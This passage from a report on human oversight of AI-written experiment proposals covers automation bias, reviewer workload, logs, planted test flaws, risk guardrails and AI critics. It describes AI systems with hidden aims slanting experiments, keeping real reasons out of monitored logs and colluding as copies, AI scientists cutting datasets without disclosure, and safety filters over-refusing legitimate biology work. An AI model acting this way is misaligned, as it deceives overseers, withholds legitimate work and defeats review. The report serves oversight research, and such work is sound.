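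The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most of these requests with the automated check. Even so, low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Users respond very differently when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. This is the best evidence against the idea that people approve whatever a machine suggests. An experiment proposal is much more like a plan than a single command, because it is long enough to be worth reading and requires a decision about what to do before the work starts. But the rejection rate isn't evidence that users would notice a hazard or a hidden aim, since most rejections may happen simply because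 users wanted something else.

The contrast probably matters for how laboratories ask for approval. A scientist who reads one proposal for a month's work is like a user reading a plan. But in a laboratory like AutoDNA, where agents change the conditions after every run, a scientist asked to approve each change would get a stream of small requests and would probably soon be approving nearly all of them.

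### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

**Difficulty of checking** seems to matter most. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. They corrected 82 per cent of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent when they had to understand the accounting rules to see the mistake. Hidden steering is more like the accounting mistakes, because to notice it the reviewer has to understand what a fair comparison would have been.

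Practical obstacles can also make an AI system's research impossible to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems, most of which do computational research. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of the systems, but the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent.

Explaining the machine's answer doesn't necessarily help reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, but could increase it in other cases. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the damage done by giving clinicians systematically biased advice.

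Citations can be especially persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether the AI system's citations supported its answer. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where the citations seemed not to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one citation seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so some of those questions may have been harder. But a slanted proposal can also cite genuine precedents, so a reviewer who looked up every reference could become more confident in the proposal without learning what it left out.

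Experience protects people to some extent, as it did the radiologists. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 91 per cent, though only 20 trainees took part. This is encouraging when a senior scientist reviews routine work in their own field, but less so when a proposal combines several fields, because the reviewer will be a novice in some of them.

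Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their workers a week before the task and found that those who liked AI and automation missed more mistakes than the sceptics did, although the sceptics also "corrected" more figures that were already right. This may matter in laboratories, where the person who approves an AI system's experiments is often the person who wanted the system.

The evidence on first impressions is mixed. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues concludes that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. Beck and colleagues found no such effect. They made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and workers treated the next seven much the same either way. Three suggestions may be too few to build trust, and months of successful experiments would be a much stronger test.

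In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Beck and colleagues found no effect from offering half their workers a chance at a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus was only 75 pence and went to the top tenth. US scientists who fail to report dangerous research risk losing federal funding, which is a far stronger incentive. Reviewers face no comparable penalty for approving a slanted experiment, and they could be held responsible only if someone discovered the slant.

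How a system presents its advice also matters. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors flawed ChatGPT recommendations in half of their cases. They report that doctors who also saw signals of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave in to wrong advice equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were short of time. More time might therefore make a reviewer's mistakes smaller but no less frequent.

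### Five proposals a week or two hundred

AI systems can write proposals much faster than people can read them. A reviewer with 20 hours a week can spend four hours on each of five proposals. If the number rises to 200, each one gets six minutes:

20 × 60 / 200 = 6 minutes

A reviewer can look up the usual comparisons and ask a colleague about an odd choice in four hours, but can only read a summary in six minutes. Giving each of the 200 proposals four hours would take 800 hours a week, or 40 reviewers working 20 hours each. GPT-5's output at Ginkgo averaged about 1,100 reaction mixtures a week, which would have left one reviewer working 20 hours a week about one minute for each.

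Time pressure favors approval. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours for 200 proposals, has doubts about one in ten, and needs half an hour to look into each doubt. The 20 doubts take ten hours, which leaves three minutes for the first look at each proposal. Approving takes no further time, so a reviewer who is running late can catch up only by questioning fewer proposals.

Beck and colleagues found that workers marked fewer figures as wrong when they also had to supply the right ones. Accuracy didn't suffer, because the workers made fewer false corrections as well as fewer true ones. Requiring reviewers to justify every rejection in writing similarly makes rejecting more work. That may be useful if rejections are usually mistaken, but less so when a missed problem does far more harm than a mistaken rejection.

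The reviewer could instead read five proposals thoroughly, chosen at random, and approve the other 195 unread. If a thorough reading caught 60 per cent of bad proposals, this would catch:

5/200 × 0.6 = 1.5 per cent of them

Reviewing every proposal for six minutes does better if it catches more than 1.5 per cent, which it probably would for obvious hazards but might not for a well-disguised aim.

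These figures are calculated as if every proposal were new. If 200 proposals are variations on one experiment with harmless ingredients, a reviewer can assess the range of variation once, as the staff at Ginkgo effectively did. The calculation matters more when each proposal is meant to answer a different question.

It is unclear how much of the extra volume will reach ethics and biosafety committees, and there seem to be no published counts of the AI-generated proposals they have received. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to fall towards zero while the cost of testing one stays high. They think automated idea generation will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench" unless institutions change, and suggest that human experts could help in the short term by pruning the proposals.

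If they are right, the limited supply of staff, equipment and materials will partly protect committees, since a laboratory has little reason to seek approval for work it lacks the resources to run. Biosafety committees tend to approve broad protocols, so most of the extra reading would fall to the lead scientist, who would choose among AI proposals mainly by promise and cost. Automated laboratories could weaken the protection that limited resources give by making experiments cheap enough to run in large numbers. Human studies will probably grow more slowly because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the supply of volunteers is limited.

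### Pilots, doctors and scientists

Scientists have some advantages over the people in these studies. A pilot may have seconds to react, and the doctors in Qazi's 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Scientists can usually take days to review an experiment proposal, read the literature and ask colleagues. They can also ask for changes, while a radiologist has to choose a category.

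These advantages are smaller than they look. Time helps only if reviewers spend it on the proposal, and a reviewer handling 200 proposals a week can't. Removing time pressure also didn't make the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* less likely to follow wrong advice. Colleagues help if they form their own opinions, but they may all overlook the same alternative if they start from the same persuasive rationale.

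Reviewers of experiments also get worse feedback than pilots or doctors. A pilot who follows a faulty instrument may find out within minutes, and a doctor may learn of a wrong diagnosis when the patient doesn't improve. But a scientist who approves a slanted experiment gets a clean result that answers the stated question, and has no reason to think anything went wrong. If they reject a good experiment, nobody runs it, so they don't learn about that mistake either. Years of reviewing could make them faster and more confident without making them better at noticing what a proposal leaves out.

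Another difference is that Chanda and colleagues' physicians wrote down their own answers before they saw the AI system's, so those who resisted bad advice had an answer of their own to go back to. Reviewers normally see the AI system's proposal first and may never have thought about which experiment they would have chosen. This probably makes them easier to lead than the physicians were, since *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system's mistakes if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

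Scientists, on the other hand, may be more critical than doctors or online workers. Finding fault with other people's experiments is a normal part of their job, and they often have to pay for the materials and do the work themselves. Someone who will spend three weeks at the bench has a good reason to ask whether the experiment is worth doing. That reason disappears when a robot does the work, so automating a laboratory may unintentionally make its reviewers less critical.

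No published study seems to have measured automation bias in scientists approving AI-written experiment plans. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) notes that most research on AI science agents tries to improve the agents, and much less helps scientists inspect and steer what the agents produce. The clinical evidence makes some bias likely, but the existing trials are compatible with a rate of either 10 or 80 per cent, and these would call for very different precautions.

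*VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents used in drug development and clinical trials, warns that automation bias, workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can all weaken human review. It therefore treats human approval as a control whose timing and effectiveness need direct evaluation. A laboratory could record how long its reviewers spend on each AI proposal and how often they change or reject one. If the time per proposal falls steadily while the approval rate climbs towards 97 per cent, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The laboratory would need to include proposals with known faults to tell which.

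## What helps reviewers find what they would otherwise miss?

Several measures could help, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on AI-written experiment proposals. Evidence from similar tasks, such as finding errors in finished papers, supports some of them, while others are sensible ideas without evidence so far. Nearly all take reviewers' time, so laboratories should probably save the slower ones for experiments that could do serious harm.

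### Answering before reading the rationale

Reviewers who start with the AI system's rationale are likely to check what it mentions and overlook what it leaves out. A laboratory could reveal each proposal in stages. Reviewers would first see only the research question and write down which experiment they would run. They would then see the design and list its hazards, the results they expect, and what they would do after each possible result. They would read the rationale last.

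In the fertiliser example, the farmer would probably have written down a comparison with the cheaper brand already on the farm, and would have been much more likely to notice that it was missing from the trial.

This procedure is untested for experiment proposals. The main reason to expect it to work is evidence from other tasks that people are less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. It won't help reviewers who know too little to think of an alternative. It is also slow, since 200 proposals at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours.

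Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested the related idea of having people make decisions before they see the results. Their AI system analysed social science data. A person had to approve the research question, and then the method for establishing cause and effect, before seeing the final estimates. At the end, the person decided whether the study was fit to publish. The system also used fixed code to prepare and analyse the data. The comparison version used the same language model, but the model wrote that code itself and no person made any decisions.

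Three experts, who didn't know which version had produced each study, found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs of the comparison version and 16 of 100 runs of the main one. Much of that improvement may have come from the fixed code. A smaller experiment, with 20 runs of each arrangement, separated the two features:

| Runs with a critical failure | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
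|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code, human decisions reduced the failures from seven runs in 20 to four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scoring also favoured the human decisions, because refusing to approve a flawed study counted as a success. That makes sense if the goal is to keep bad claims out of journals, but a person who refused every study would have had no failures. In the main experiment, 35 per cent of the runs with human decisions still lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect, more than twice the share counted as failures.

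Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe how people behaved at these decision points. They don't know how long anyone spent on a decision, what information that person looked at, or whether someone else would have decided differently. They also didn't try moving the early decisions to after the results, so the experiment can't show that the timing mattered.

One of their cases shows how a person and fixed code can work together. An AI system proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. A standard test in the fixed code showed that the groups being compared were already diverging before the scheme began. The system's early drafts played this down, but the person refused to approve the study.

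Reviewers decide whether to approve an experiment before they see its results, so laboratories already have part of this arrangement. They could also commit in writing to what they would do after each possible result. Reviewers who had to write "if the compound passes, we will scale up production" might be quicker to ask how often an unsafe compound would pass.

### Logs and code

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* provides the most direct evidence that access to an AI system's records helps to expose bad research choices. The study examined two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failures:

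- choosing benchmarks (standard datasets for testing a method) that make good results easy to get
- data leakage, which means letting a method learn from the data that will later test it
- misusing metrics, for example by reporting only the most flattering measure of performance
- post-hoc selection, which means trying many versions and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

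The researchers invented a puzzle so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a string of coloured shapes was acceptable under a hidden rule.

To study how the systems chose benchmarks, the researchers made 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled their order for every run. Each dataset came with the best score that earlier methods had supposedly achieved, which was higher for the easier ones. The systems had to choose four datasets.

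When The AI Scientist v2 could see those scores, 47.1 per cent of its choices came from the easiest level. When the researchers removed the scores, the share fell to 18.0 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from random choice. The system may have been favouring easy tests, or it may have treated a high score as a sign of a good dataset. Only about a third of its research plans named a benchmark.

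Agent Laboratory chose datasets without regard to their difficulty. In 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list. A system choosing at random would pick those four about once in 4,845 runs.

The results for the other failures were mixed. To check for leakage, the researchers gave wrong labels to 20 or 30 per cent of the test data, so that accuracy on an honest test could hardly exceed 80 or 70 per cent. They found no sign that either system had peeked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 cut down the dataset or made up its own in five of 20 runs, and reported accuracy above 97 per cent in four of those five. Its papers didn't always disclose the change. Agent Laboratory made similar changes in two runs and disclosed neither.

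There was no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering metrics, but the order of metrics in the instructions affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. When one of two equally valid metrics came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs. When the other came first, it usually reported both.

The evidence for post-hoc selection was stronger. Both systems compare several versions of their research and pick one to develop or report. The researchers took five versions and swapped their test results, so that the version with the worst results in training appeared to do best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that version before the swap, but picked it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

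Nobody had given either system a hidden objective. A reviewer who finds a slanted choice of test therefore has good reason to change the test but only weak evidence of steering.

The researchers then measured how well an auditor could detect the four failures. For each one, they assembled 200 cases, half of which contained it. The auditor saw either the finished paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code:

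| Failure | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51.4 per cent of the time from the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 74.0 per cent of the time with the logs and code.

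The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, told which failure to look for. No human reviewers took part, and people might miss more in a long log or notice things that the model didn't. The researchers planted the failures that were rare or absent in the systems' own work, and edited the logs to match. Even with the extra records, the auditor wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound cases. If one case in 100 contained a failure, as in the earlier example about hidden aims, 2.6 per cent of the auditor's flags would be correct.

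For an experiment proposal, the useful records would be the literature searches, simulations and earlier drafts behind it. They might show that the system had considered a better test and dropped it. These records take little effort to store but a lot to read, and developers often don't release them. The study also warns that its methods may miss problems that never appear in the logs. A system that expected people to read its logs might keep its real reasons out of them.

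### The alternatives that the system rejected

A laboratory could require the system to include in every proposal the alternatives it rejected, with each one's expected information gain, cost, known hazards and reason for rejection. This would help reviewers notice slanted tests and unstated questions. For instance, a proposal for the lenient safety assay would have to list the decisive test as a rejected alternative.

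This measure is also untested, and a system with a hidden objective could get around a simple version. It could list only weak alternatives, or describe the good ones flatly, as the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did with the books they weren't promoting. Reviewers can make such evasion harder by taking the list of alternatives from the logs instead of a summary written afterwards. They can also add their own alternative and have independent software recalculate a few of the scores.

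The benchmark experiment suggests another check. A reviewer could shuffle the list of candidates or hide the scores, then see whether the system still proposes the same experiment. If its choice follows the order of the list, the rationale doesn't explain the choice. This check takes a little computing time and no knowledge of the subject. It wouldn't expose a preference for a particular supplier, though, because shuffling the list wouldn't change that preference.

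### The whole series of proposals

Some problems are visible only across many proposals, such as a dangerous procedure split into harmless steps or a comparison that the system leaves out every time. A laboratory could keep a table with one row per proposal and columns for the materials, the comparison, the supplier and the data collected. Someone would read down the columns every month or so.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* describes a more elaborate version. FARS, an AI scientist system, wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours of continuous running. AIMC displays 103 of them on a map that groups similar papers together, and charts the weaknesses that an automated reviewer kept finding. Some of these weaknesses, including weak comparisons with existing methods, were more common in low-scoring papers, a pattern that no single paper could have revealed.

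This demonstrated the software but did not test whether people who use it catch more problems, so its benefit to reviewers is unproven. The main practical difficulty is that no one may have the whole series of proposals, since committees and funders rarely see individual designs and a system may divide its proposals among several laboratories. Pooling the records would require scientists to share unpublished ideas with competitors, and many would refuse.

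### Private judgements before discussion

When a panel meets, the first or most senior person to speak can influence everyone else. Greene and colleagues recommend that members first think in private, then each share their initial views in full before discussion starts. They also want reviewers to give more than a risk score on the review form, by describing what could be harmed and how, for example through an accidental escape from the laboratory. Two reviewers who both give a project 4 out of 5 may be worried about different things.

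The advice is based on general research into how groups make decisions, and it hasn't been tested on dual-use panels or on panels that look for hidden steering. But following it takes only a few minutes per meeting and leaves a record of how much the members disagreed. It can't help a panel if nobody on it sees a problem, which would happen in nearly a quarter of five-person panels reviewing the insect project.

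Private judgements are also less useful if everyone consults the same AI system first, because a panel of five may then offer little more than one independent opinion. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper raised the same problems at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The overlap rose from 12.0 per cent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 per cent for 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than other pairs.

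### Test proposals with known flaws

Reviewers who hardly ever see a bad proposal may stop looking for one, and nobody will know how many they miss. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. This lets them measure how many threats each screener catches and give screeners regular feedback. A laboratory could likewise add harmless proposals that contain known flaws to its reviewers' normal work.

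Some evidence suggests that this would improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that were usually absent, such as a T among Ls. Mixing in extra trials that always contained a target helped the students find the rare targets in the ordinary trials. In one experiment, with 32 students, the share they found rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit seems to have come from making targets feel more common, not from feedback alone. Becker and colleagues also list simpler remedies from earlier research that had not solved the problem, such as making people wait before they answer.

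However, when students looked for both T and O but the extra trials contained only one of them, they became no better at finding the other. Similarly, if planted proposals contained only chemical hazards, reviewers might get better at spotting chemical hazards but no better at noticing a missing comparison. Finding letters is also very different from judging an experiment, and this measure is untested for proposals.

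In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle, clear and blatant errors into real papers and also had the reviewers read clean copies. A laboratory that did the same with proposals could learn how obvious a flaw has to be before its panel notices, and how often the panel objects to sound work.

Measuring a panel's hit rate accurately takes many tests. If a panel catches 10 of 20 planted flaws, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. If it catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 per cent. At one test a month, 100 tests would take more than eight years, so panels would need to pool their results. Somebody also has to write convincing fake proposals, and reviewers have to spend time on them.

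### Blocking experiments above a set risk

The measures so far rely on people to find the problem. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail for their Scientist AI that would instead block any proposal before human review if its estimated risk of harm was above a threshold. If some plausible interpretations of a safety rule imply harm, the guardrail can favour the safest option.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails in a simple simulated world where some actions could kill the agent. A very cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent survived but achieved little. A loose one usually underestimated the danger of the riskiest actions, and the agent often died.

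A limit on each experiment also doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose that the threshold is 1 per cent and a laboratory runs 100 experiments, each with a 0.9 per cent chance of causing harm. All of them would pass, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is:

1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

In their newer paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore set one threshold for each answer and another for the system's whole period of use. They also compare the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, so the guardrail blocks an answer that would raise the odds of harm too much. They note that a separate analysis is needed when withholding an answer is itself risky, as it might be with an urgent vaccine trial.

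Nobody has built the full Scientist AI, so this guardrail is untested on real proposals. The safeguards on current AI models work differently, and they do badly at a similar task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

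Most refusals came from filters that seemed to react to alarming words before the model had examined the task. The hazards were in attached data, such as a file containing a protein sequence, so the filters often missed them. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the tasks instead of performing them, some models recognised a few more hazards. This result is only preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests.

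A guardrail wouldn't block a slanted fertiliser trial unless someone had defined misleading a farmer as a harm and found a way to estimate how likely it was. The guardrail could also make reviewers less careful, because a proposal that has passed an automated check looks safe. Showing reviewers the estimated probability of harm and the reasons for it, instead of just a pass, would at least let them question the estimate.

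### A second AI system as critic

An AI critic could read every proposal and list possible hazards, missing comparisons and unstated questions. It wouldn't get tired after the first 50, and it could cover subjects the reviewer doesn't know.

AI reviewers are already good at finding ordinary faults in papers. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. The best found 70.6 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81.1 per cent in the machine-learning papers. Most reviewers had false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. The choice of model mattered a great deal. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent.

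AI critics can also notice problems that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues that no human reviewer had raised. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers were weaker on the conventions of specialised fields and tended to exaggerate minor problems. *PRISM* (2026) found that one AI reviewer identified 64 per cent of the critical flaws that a pool of reviewers had together found, while human reviews included 31 per cent.

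None of these studies tested whether a critic can find a hidden aim in an experiment proposal, or showed whether a scientist who reads the criticisms makes better decisions. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR in which reviewers could receive AI feedback on reviews they had already written. Twenty-seven per cent revised their reviews, which became longer and, according to assessors, more informative. Having a critic comment after the reviewer has finished a draft seems a good approach, because it preserves the reviewer's independent judgement.

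A critic is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system that wrote the proposal. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems will both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

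Suppose that the proposer accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the critic accepts 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 false claims, such as "this step is harmless", the proposer would accept 100. How many of those 100 the critic also accepts depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between their mistakes | Proposer's mistakes that the critic misses |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 of 100 |
| 0.3 | 25 of 100 |
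| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 of 100 |

The critic is equally accurate in every row, so its accuracy alone doesn't tell a laboratory how much protection it provides.

Using a model from another developer as a reviewer may only partly prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, but that accurate models tend to share mistakes even when different developers made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

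Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that, by one method of reading the models' verdicts, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and by another method that share rose slightly. A critic from a different family is still worth using if it is just as accurate, but a laboratory shouldn't expect much from the change alone.

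The problem could be worse with hidden objectives, because a critic that is a copy of the proposer may have the same objective and therefore a reason to approve the proposal. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a related objection to having one Scientist AI check another's experiments: if the design is trustworthy, it is unclear why the second system is needed.

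Giving the critic different evidence may help more than using a critic from a different developer. Zubeldia and colleagues tested several AI reviewers, one of which had to fetch and read the papers a manuscript cited. It caught 46.7 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7 per cent. It had no advantage in machine learning, probably because the other models' training had covered that literature better. A critic of experiment proposals could similarly read the logs, recalculate the information gain or search for a cheaper test.

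Each of these tasks produces something a reviewer can check, such as a number or a quotation. The critic's list of concerns is harder to use, especially if it has 50 items. A laboratory could limit the list to the three most serious concerns. It could also test the critic on the same planted flaws it uses to test its human reviewers. If the critic and the panel keep missing the same flaws, adding another copy of the critic is unlikely to help.
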